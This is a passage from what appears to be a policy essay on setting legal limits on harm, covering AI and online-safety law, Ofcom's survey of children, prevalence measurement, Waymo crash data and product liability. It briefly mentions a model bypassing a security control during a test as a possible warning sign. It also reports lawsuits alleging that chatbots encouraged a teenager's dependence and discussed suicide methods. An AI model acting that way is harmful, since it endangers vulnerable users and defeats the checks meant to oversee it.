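The general-purpose code comes closer to a stopping rule. Its safety chapter covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mainly because of the computing power used to train them. Firms must consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the firm defines measurable tiers, such as how much a model can help a novice trying to make a pathogen. It then decides which tiers are acceptable and adds a margin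 for error. If a model's risk is unacceptable after allowing for that margin, the firm must not go ahead as planned and has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

The firm still draws the line itself, although the AI Office sees the framework and can object. A firm may decline to sign, as Meta did, or sign only part, as xAI did with the safety chapter. The Act's duties still bind both companies, but where they have not signed, they have to show compliance in some other way. Signing gives a firm a recognised way to show compliance, which is weaker than the formal presumption of compliance that comes with following a standard.

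SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. These thresholds determine which risks a developer's framework must discuss, but they do not limit how much of that risk the developer may take. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. Because a developer breaks the law if it skips strict tests it promised, but not if it promises very little and does it, companies have a reason to promise less. However, the frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare a thin one with a rival's.

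Legislators had some excuse for leaving the acceptable level of risk open. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a given model will contribute to a biological attack, so nobody could test whether it met a limit of, say, one in a million a year. Process duties at least produce records that somebody might later use to set a limit. Until then, proof that a firm has complied is weak evidence that its system is safe. The AI duties are also too new for anyone to tell whether the work they require reduces harm. The best test of that so far comes from social media.

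### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users post content for one another. Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible when the British government set out the plan in 2019. In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript), he said the government could have either given platforms a list of dos and don'ts or placed a general duty of care on them. He chose the duty of care because he thought a list would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

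Under the Act, a service must assess the risks it poses, take proportionate measures against them and keep records of both. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had two further duties. These services must use systems and processes designed to prevent children from encountering *primary priority content*, the Act's term for the worst kinds of lawful content: pornography, and material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. They must also protect children from *priority content*, such as bullying, hateful or violent material and dangerous stunts. Although the duty aims at an outcome, it applies to a service's systems, so a service does not break the law each time a child sees such a post. A court would ask whether the systems were adequate. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

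"Proportionate systems and processes" gives an engineer little guidance, so Parliament told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to write codes of practice. The codes list concrete measures, which for children include checking users' ages, offering a button to reject unwanted recommendations, letting children turn off comments on their posts, and adding a child to a group chat only after the child accepts an invitation.

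The codes are also a legal safe harbour. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that the regulator must treat a provider that has adopted every applicable measure as complying with the wider duty. A provider may take "alternative measures" instead, but it must then record what it did, explain how this meets the duty, and consider users' free expression and privacy, so most compliance departments will find the listed measures safer.

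Suppose a company that runs a video app finds in its risk assessment that children regularly come across self-harm in the app's livestreams. The code has no measure about livestreams, and the company adopts every measure the code does have. Ofcom must then treat the company as complying with the duty, even though the company knows about the danger and has done nothing about it. Compliance now depends on whether the company has adopted the listed measures, rather than on whether it protects children adequately.

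### The dispute over listed measures

Campaigners had warned MPs of this in February 2025. In 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), the children's charity 5Rights, the Online Safety Act Network and nine other organisations argued that Parliament had written duties based on outcomes and that Ofcom was replacing them with specific processes and actions. Ofcom's own register of risks described the dangers of livestreaming, posts that disappear after a short time, and recommendation systems that lead children into "rabbit holes". The draft children's code contained 40 measures but still did not cover these features. Most of the measures relied on moderation, reporting and complaints, which took effect only once a risk was active.

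They also objected to how Ofcom chose its measures. Ofcom wanted evidence that a measure worked and an estimate of its cost, which favoured practices the industry had already tried. Companies hold much of the evidence about new safeguards, so a safeguard they never test stays out of the code. The campaigners complained that Ofcom's code on illegal content had weakened the duty to take such content down by requiring removal only where "technically feasible". That wording can excuse a service from removing anything, whereas in Article 50(2) it qualifies how good a mark must be.

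Some companies disliked the safe harbour too, for different reasons. In replies that Ofcom summarises, Airbnb argued that an overly prescriptive code would lead providers to adopt the listed measure when they might otherwise have invested in something more effective. Google and the trade body techUK feared penalties for firms that chose alternatives, and Meta wanted more than one way to qualify for each measure. Others, including the child protection charity NSPCC, worried that services that already went beyond the codes might reduce their protections.

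Ofcom bases its answer on the Act, which requires the measures to be clear, and detailed enough for providers to understand what they entail in practice. In a passage quoted in the 5Rights Foundation briefing, Ofcom also said that it could recommend only measures it had assessed and found proportionate. It could not assess an open-ended duty to mitigate every risk that a provider might identify. It preferred to put a first set of measures into force quickly and add to them. It has continued to add to them, and on 16 November 2026 it announced stronger rules against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

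Both sides are partly right about the law. Much of what the campaigners disliked follows from the Online Safety Act itself, because Parliament wrote both the safe harbour and the demand for clarity and detail into it. But a measure can be both clear and broad. The Online Safety Act Network proposed one that would have required every provider to address all the risks identified in its own assessment. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to do something similar, by reducing each risk they find until the remaining risk is acceptable. A drafter could combine clarity and breadth with a clause such as: "The safe harbour does not extend to a risk that the provider has identified and that no measure in the code addresses. For each such risk, the provider must take reasonable steps and record them." Firms would lose some certainty, and a few might look less hard for risks, so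 the clause would need to be paired with a penalty for careless assessments.

Providers may carry out risk assessments carelessly. In December 2025 Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reported that a substantial number of the risk assessments Ofcom had reviewed were inconsistent or incomplete. Providers often gave little attention to risks from a service's design, and in several assessments they did not say how they would monitor whether their measures worked.

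### Children's exposure before and after

Ofcom surveys children about what they see online, which makes it possible to compare the duties with results. Twice a year it questions an online panel of children recruited through their parents. The questions about harmful content are for those aged 11 to 17. They read a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content and say which they saw or heard in the past four weeks. Ofcom tested the wording of the list with children beforehand, and it does not show the children any of the content.

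Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, compares two rounds of research. The first reached 1,396 children in March and April 2025, before the new duties began. The second reached 1,625 children in November and December 2025, about four months after they began.

| Children aged 11–17, over four weeks | Before the duties | Four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any listed harmful content | 70% | 73% |
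| Saw primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them (asked without the list) | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom's October report, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), extended the comparison to nine months. It is the first of the reports that the Act requires at least every three years. It found no significant change in the proportion of children exposed to harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), and no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, put this finding to Wright and the other witnesses on 3 November.

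Over the same period, firms did much of what the codes recommend, and a regulator that counted only activity would have reported a major success. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of Ofcom's data, reports more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All ten of the most popular pornography sites in the UK now check ages.

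### What the comparison can and cannot show

The survey is large enough to rule out a big improvement. If the children were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the change in exposure to primary priority content would be

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,396 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,625) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The measured rise of 1 point is thus compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4, and the real range is somewhat wider because a panel is not a random sample. The survey would almost certainly have detected a drop in exposure of a quarter within four months, from 30 per cent to 22 or 23. "No significant change" means that any effect of the duties on this measure was small or was offset by something else.

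The comparison cannot separate those two possibilities. The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

effect = observed change − change that would have occurred anyway.

If exposure rose by 1 point but would otherwise have risen by 6, the duties spared 5 children in every hundred. If it would otherwise have fallen by 2 points, the duties raised exposure by 3 points. Surveying the same country before and after the duties took effect measures only the actual change. To estimate the change that would have happened without them, researchers would need a similar survey, over the same months, in a country that introduced no such duties. Even that comparison would understate the effect if platforms changed their products worldwide.

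The survey's first round is also an imperfect baseline. The Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, as that round began, and some services may have prepared early for the children's duties. The two rounds also took place in different seasons, one in spring and the other in the run-up to Christmas. The nine-month mark falls in April, so this seasonal difference does not affect the October finding.

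The survey also relies on children's memory. Ofcom concedes that children may interpret the categories in their own way, but expects them to do so consistently from one round to the next, so that the trend is still reliable. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary misunderstandings, but less safe after a year of publicity about online harm, which could lead children to recognise and report things they would once have scrolled past. The share who told an adult about harmful content they had seen rose from 10 to 15 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

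The headline figure is also blunt, because it counts how many children saw harmful content, not how often they saw it. A girl who saw forty posts about extreme dieting before the duties began and four afterwards counts as exposed both times. The measures in Ofcom's code might therefore have done some good that the figure doesn't show. But children in the survey also recalled seeing nearly five different kinds of harmful content on average, and that number stayed level too. It should have fallen if they were coming across much less harmful content.

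Chance would not easily explain the fall from 29 to 24 per cent in the bottom row of the table. Ofcom suggests that the worst content may have declined, but warns that children may misremember what they saw and how they felt. The fall could also mean that children have become harder to upset. The share who said they were always or mostly happy that what they saw was suitable for their age dropped from 81 to 74 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a decline in upsetting content. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026), a review for the charity Internet Matters, found some evidence of positive change. To get a firmer answer, a legislature could have required services to adopt certain measures in stages, with the order of services chosen at random, and compared children's experiences on early and late adopters.

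### Why exposure may not have fallen

Keeley asked the witnesses, who had all helped to shape the Act, whether it could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform. Wright, who admitted to feeling a parent's responsibility for the Act, thought its structure was sound. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that new online harms multiply all the time, so a lack of overall progress might mean that the law was keeping pace with a growing problem. He also thought the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than the regulator was prepared to do.

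The survey can only partly support his first point. Ofcom left newly added categories out of its comparison, so a new kind of harm would not have raised the figures. An increase in bullying or dangerous stunts would have raised them, and bullying did increase.

Lorna Woods, the emerita professor of internet law whose work inspired the duty of care, said exposure had not yet fallen because the codes arrived late and enforcement has barely begun, which also makes the regime hard to judge. If she is right, exposure should start to fall in later rounds as Ofcom investigates and fines. She also observed that the Act specifically mentions effective takedown systems and highly effective age checks, and that Ofcom's codes have concentrated on these. A few examples named in a statute can therefore become most of what the regulator works on, even if Parliament meant them as a minimum.

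Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, thought Ofcom was reading the Act too narrowly. Ofcom had told the committee that platforms have no obligation to look for illegal content before anyone complains. Collins thought they do, because the Act requires them to prevent access to such content. He contrasted the Act with a new Canadian bill that expressly rules out a duty to scan. He may well be right, but most of what the survey measures, such as posts about eating disorders, is lawful for adults, so a different reading of the illegal-content duty would not change these figures much.

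The survey itself points to a duller explanation, that many children have not yet met the new protections. Ofcom found that the share of children with social media profiles who recalled being asked their age rose from 41 to 51 per cent. Among those asked, the share who met a check stronger than typing in a date of birth rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10 per cent of these children before and 22 per cent after. The proportion doubled, and nearly four in five still recalled no such check. (Some services estimate age in the background, which children would not notice, and not every service has to check.)

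The code recommends that some services add a child to a group chat only after the child has agreed. But among children who had joined or been invited to a group chat, the share who said that a service had added them automatically rose from 28 to 33 per cent.

Personal feeds remained the most common route to harmful content, named by 37 per cent of children in the first round and 35 per cent in the second. In May 2026 STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’* reported that TikTok and YouTube had committed to no significant changes to their feeds, and that Ofcom was demanding more detail from both, and from Meta. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share who saw some of it on TikTok rose from 35 to 42 per cent, while YouTube's share fell from 32 to 25 per cent and Facebook's from 30 to 23. The national figure stayed level even though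 the figures for individual services moved in opposite directions. The safe harbour does not distinguish between these services as long as each can show that it has adopted the listed measures.

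## Writing a limit on harm

A platform can adopt every measure in Ofcom's code while the children who use it see as much harmful material as before. An outcome rule is meant to prevent this by limiting the exposure itself. The sample cap for fake nudes, for example, would allow no more than one forbidden view in every 100,000. Before putting such a limit into law, a drafter has to decide which events count, what unit of use they are counted against, who measures them, what baseline makes the limit reasonable, and what happens to a firm that exceeds it.

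### The event that counts

Legislators care about injuries, so injuries are the natural thing to count. This works fairly well for road injuries, because police and hospitals record most of the serious ones. But the victim of a fake nude may never find out, or may tell nobody, so a regulator has to count something else, such as views, reports or removals, and these can change without any change in harm.

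X's recent promises to Ofcom show that a target can count something far removed from the harm, in this case how quickly X reviews user reports. In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social networks handle illegal hate and terrorist content that users report. On 15 May, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had agreed to review such reports within 24 hours on average, calculated over three months, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. The targets cover only UK reports made through X's dedicated tool for illegal content. X also agreed to send Ofcom quarterly performance data for a year.

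X met the targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom accepted that reviews had become faster but still doubted how effectively X takes down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. *Contenuti illegali su X*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reported that Ofcom would test X's data itself. The article also inferred that users were reposting the same material.

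X promised to "review and assess" reports, which is different from removing anything. A moderator who looks at a terrorist video within five minutes and wrongly leaves it up has helped X meet its target. A post that a million people watch and nobody reports never enters the figures. And the targets leave room for long delays. If X reviews 85 per cent of reports in 10 hours and the other 15 per cent in 100 hours, the average is

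0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 hours,

which satisfies both targets, even if the slow 15 per cent includes the posts that spread fastest.

Even people who follow the subject closely confuse review with removal. The campaign group Good Law Project, whose complaint helped prompt Ofcom's work, told supporters that X had committed to a mean removal time of under 24 hours. In Ofcom's announcement, the head of Tech Against Terrorism welcomed better "removal times".

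Fast review still matters because X can't remove a reported post until somebody has looked at it. A target closer to the harm would count the views an illegal post receives between the first report and its removal. Somebody outside X would also have to recheck a sample of the posts X decided to leave up.

### The unit of use

A raw count of harmful events rises as a service grows, so most outcome rules use a rate. The choice of denominator can change which firm looks more dangerous. Suppose two image services each have 10 million users and each produce 1,000 forbidden images in a quarter, but one makes 100 million images in total and the other makes 10 million. The smaller producer's rate is ten times higher per image, although the two services have the same rate per user. A limit on the rate still allows the number of victims to grow with the service, so a drafter worried about rapid growth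 might also cap the total count.

Large platforms mostly use prevalence, which counts per view. Nobody can label every view, so they estimate it in three steps.

1. *Sampling.* The platform draws views at random from its records for the period. It samples views rather than posts, so a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to turn up as a post that one person saw.
2. *Labelling.* Reviewers look at what each sampled view showed and decide whether it falls into the forbidden class.
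3. *Estimating.* The platform divides the number of forbidden views by the size of the sample. If reviewers find 11 in a sample of 10,000, the estimate is 0.11 per cent, and the true figure probably lies between about 0.05 and 0.2 per cent.

Facebook's first published figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000.

Measuring much rarer content requires a very large sample. If the rate is at a limit of one view in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 views contains one forbidden view on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. To measure the rate to within about 20 per cent, reviewers would need to label about 9.6 million views, enough to find about 96 forbidden ones.

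Platforms can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble. Suppose software marks 1 per cent of all views as suspicious. Reviewers label 5,000 of the suspicious views and find that 400 are forbidden, or 8 per cent. They also label 5,000 of the remaining views and find one, or 0.02 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of all views gives

prevalence = 0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

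The single view from the unsuspicious group accounts for about a fifth of the estimate. If reviewers had missed it, the result would have been 0.08 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask how many views reviewers labelled in the group that the software classified as safe.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more as the content gets rarer. If p is the true prevalence, s the share of forbidden views that reviewers recognise, and f the share of permitted views that they wrongly label as forbidden, then

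measured prevalence = ps + (1 − p)f.

If a platform is exactly at the limit of one forbidden view in 100,000, and its reviewers recognise 95 per cent of forbidden views but wrongly label one permitted view in 1,000 as forbidden, its measured prevalence will be about 101 in 100,000, or about a hundred times the limit. Checking every view labelled forbidden a second time would remove most of this error, and would take little work because there are few such views.

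#### Why Facebook favoured prevalence

In 2018 Facebook appointed outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance to examine three measures it published about its moderation: prevalence, the number of items it had acted on, and the share of those items it had found before a user reported them. Plumb, then Facebook's head of product policy research, summarised the result in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The advisers thought all three measures reasonable and likened prevalence to the way law enforcement authorities measure crime. Plumb called the findings on prevalence the crux of their report.

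The number of removals cannot show whether a site is getting cleaner, because it depends on both how much forbidden content users post and how much of it the platform removes. If users post 1,200 forbidden items and the platform removes 1,000, 200 remain. If users post 10,000 the next year and the platform removes 2,000, removals have doubled but 8,000 items remain, so prevalence would normally rise.

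Prevalence also doesn't show how many people see or post forbidden content. The advisers noticed this and wanted Facebook to publish figures comparable to the counts of victims and offenders in crime statistics. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, people who each view 1,000 posts a week see one forbidden post on average. But if the algorithm sends all the forbidden posts to 1 per cent of users, each of them sees 100 a week and everyone else sees none. For posts that encourage self-harm, this concentration is surely worse than an even spread, although prevalence is the same.

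### Who measures

The platform usually estimates prevalence itself because it holds the records of who viewed what. Facebook's advisers reviewed its methods and, according to Plumb, found its checks on the accuracy of moderation well designed "if executed as described". That condition matters if a fine depends on the estimate. The company, now called Meta, later had Ernst & Young review its figures.

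A regulator can collect its own evidence through surveys like Ofcom's or through test accounts, but it cannot sample views of content without the company's data, which the company may resist handing over. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all three companies have challenged Ofcom's demands and that X called them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, wants to publish more measurements of what happens to users. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said the test of Ofcom's work was "whether more people have been better looked after" rather than its days in court.

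An outcome rule should require firms to report how much their systems are used as well as the harm, so that others can calculate the rate of harm. American rules require driverless car operators to report crashes to the federal road safety agency, but not how far their cars drive. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, volunteers its driverless mileage, but its rivals do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

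When only the user sees the pictures a private image generator makes, an auditor who samples views has to look at users' private pictures, some of them intimate and lawful. A legislature may prefer to measure complaints for these generators, even though that figure will miss most victims.

### The baseline, and the evidence from driverless cars

Whether a limit of one in 100,000 is strict or lax depends on the baseline. Driverless cars are the strongest case for outcome rules because their baseline is unusually good. Humans drive the same streets, police record their injuries, and the robotaxis log every mile.

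Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

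Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,023. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal agency. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It excludes freeways. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That adjustment makes Waymo look somewhat better, but the conclusion holds without it, as the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage 74 per cent.

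The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and excludes duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

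Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may come from a different product than today's. He also believes the cars need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt.

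Waymo has a good answer on empty cars, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent. On software, it replies that researchers routinely pool versions of a safety technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that splitting the data would make each result less certain. These points are true, but a regulator deciding whether to allow next month's version still needs some evidence about that version. The objections limit how far the result extends, but they give me no reason to doubt it for ordinary streets in the cities studied.

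#### Average drivers and careful ones

Waymo's human-driver baseline includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called safer-than-human driving "better than nothing" but still "an unlivable standard".

Britain chose a stricter baseline in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must write safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they improve road safety in Great Britain. The quoted phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether a motorist fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

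The British standard is harder to turn into a number. Police can record how many crashes involve drunk drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo gives this reason for comparing its cars with the average driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs, but the "half" is an assumption. A regulator can still apply the careful driver standard to a single incident without statistics, by asking whether a careful driver would have done what the car did.

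### What follows a breach

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

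The department had seen similar incidents in May, which led to an earlier restriction. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software could take them into a closed freeway construction zone. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July, and its cars kept entering construction zones.

A regulator that looked only at Waymo's average would have had no reason to act. But that average, the 82 per cent figure, came from surface streets because Waymo had too few freeway miles to include, so it wasn't evidence about the department's concern. Even a good freeway average could hide a dangerous fault in one situation. Road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and a regulator that waited for the fault to show up in the injury rate would have acted only after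 someone was hit.

The ban may also reduce safety. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, some passengers who switch to human drivers will be hurt. The department limited that risk by leaving the cars on city streets, where the evidence that they are safer is strong. Waymo can return to freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

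Suspension is one of the more severe consequences a statute can impose. Others include closer monitoring, a compulsory improvement plan, a fixed fine, or a fine that grows with the excess. Ofcom's announcement of X's undertakings attached no penalty to missing the targets, though X's wider duties under the Online Safety Act remain enforceable.

Whatever the consequence of a breach, the drafter has to say how certain the breach must be. Suppose a regulator samples enough views that a platform exactly at the limit would average 100 forbidden ones. By chance, such a platform would exceed 100 nearly half the time. If the regulator must prove a breach with 95 per cent confidence, it can act only when the count exceeds about 117. If the platform must prove compliance with the same confidence, it needs a count of about 83 or lower. Between those numbers, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome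 depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Harms too rare to count

When a harm is rare, a record with no harm in it can mean very little. Suppose that each use of a system causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

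When a harm has not occurred in n uses, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If driverless cars passed 300 construction closures without entering any, the true rate of entering them could still be as high as one in 100. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one use in a million, a firm needs about 3 million uses without it. A single harmful case raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

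A popular chatbot may have 3 million conversations in a few days, but somebody has to judge whether each one caused harm, and some harm happens weeks later. The uses must also be independent and typical. Three million test prompts generated from ten templates provide much less evidence than 3 million conversations with different people. When the provider releases a new model, the old record becomes weaker evidence, for the reason Reimer gave about cars.

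Road deaths are rare enough per mile that a fleet's death rate is hard to measure. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

The method does not work for catastrophes. A regulator would need 30,000 years of safe operation to show that one AI system has less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, or 3,000 years with ten equivalent systems, but developers replace their models within months. A fine for exceeding the limit would also come only after a disaster had killed the people the rule was meant to protect.

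A partial remedy is to count *precursors*, the more frequent events that come before a disaster. California, for example, acted on entry into a closed construction zone, a precursor to hitting a worker. For an AI model, precursors might include a user getting working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, or a model bypassing a security control during a test. Counting them lets a regulator act sooner, but nobody knows how many precursors would normally come before a catastrophe.

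#### Thresholds for estimated risk

Older industries with rare disasters limit the *estimated* probability of harm. American and European aviation regulators require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could demonstrate that by flying, because it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft.

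Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause that disables both systems, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The result depends heavily on whether the engineers have found the shared causes. In aviation, they can check their work against decades of data on parts and accidents.

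An AI developer has much less to work with. To estimate the risk that a model helps somebody to carry out a biological attack, it might multiply the number of serious attempts each year by the increase in each attempt's chance of success. If experts think there could be between 1 and 100 attempts, and that the model adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to the chance of success, then

lowest estimate = 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 extra attacks a year,

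highest estimate = 100 × 0.01 = 1 extra attack a year.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. A limit of one extra attack per thousand years would forbid the model under the highest estimate and permit it under the lowest, so the drafter has to specify which estimate to use. The clause could read, "A provider may not release a model if the upper end of the range estimated by assessors appointed by the regulator exceeds the limit." With ranges this wide, that clause might block nearly every advanced model, while one that used the lower end might block none.

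A threshold of this kind is a system rule with a limit on harm written into it, because a regulator applies it before anyone has observed the harm. Compared with waiting for harm, it lets the state act before release and makes the legislature say publicly how much risk it will accept, a decision the AI laws described earlier mostly leave to firms. Assessors can also revise their risk estimates as precursors accumulate. For now, those estimates are probably too uncertain to decide a release on their own. It is more workable to use them to help set limits on what a model can do, such as how far it helps a novice in a laboratory test, since evaluators can measure that more directly.

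### Paying for each proven harm

Product liability deals with harm case by case. The injured person sues, and if she proves her case, the firm pays for what she lost. Nobody has to choose an acceptable rate of harm or estimate how common the harm is. Because the firm pays for every injury, it has a financial reason to keep preventing them even when its rate of harm is low enough that a cap would require no further improvement.

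The strength of this incentive depends on how many victims sue and win. Suppose a product injures 1,000 people and each loses €50,000, a total of €50 million. If 5 per cent of them sue successfully, the firm pays €2.5 million. A safety measure that costs €10 million and prevents half the injuries would save victims €25 million but save the firm only €1.25 million, so on cost alone the firm would not adopt it. A cap on injuries would not depend on who sues if the regulator measured the injuries itself.

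#### The EU's new directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the firm was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

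The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The victim of a fake nude could therefore claim for diagnosed depression but not, under this directive, for humiliation or the invasion of her privacy. A third party's contribution does not reduce the provider's liability to her, so the provider could not avoid liability by blaming the user who requested the picture. She would still have to show that the service was defective.

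Claimants rarely have access to a model's test results or logs, so the directive makes their case easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so injured people can use breaches of system rules to support their claims. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The firm may rebut each of these presumptions.

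#### Chatbots and causation

American courts have begun to hear similar claims about chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

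The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

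In such a case, a court has to ask whether the person would have died without the chatbot. Statistics can rarely answer that for one person. If R₀ is the risk of death without the product and R₁ the higher risk with it, the share of users' deaths that the product caused is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁.

Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of death among its users in some group from 10 to 15 per 100,000. It has then caused a third of the deaths among those users, so the statistical probability that it caused any one of them is 33 per cent. Civil courts in the United States usually require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, so on statistics alone every family would lose. If the chatbot instead raised the risk to 25 per 100,000, the probability would be 60 per cent and every family could win, including those whose child would have died anyway.

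Chat logs can strengthen or weaken an individual claim because they may record what the chatbot told someone in the hours before a death, but they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. A regulator enforcing a cap has an easier problem, since it needs to know how many extra deaths a product causes but not which ones. It could in principle learn this number by comparing similar groups of people with and without access to the product.

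Liability also stops working as an incentive once the harm exceeds what a firm can pay. A firm worth €1 billion that causes €50 billion of damage can lose at most €1 billion, so the other €49 billion hardly affects its decisions. Partly for this reason, many countries require nuclear operators and motorists to carry insurance. Insurers will charge more to cover a dangerous product, but they have no more data on past losses from AI catastrophes than regulators do.

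## Checking whether a rule is obeyed

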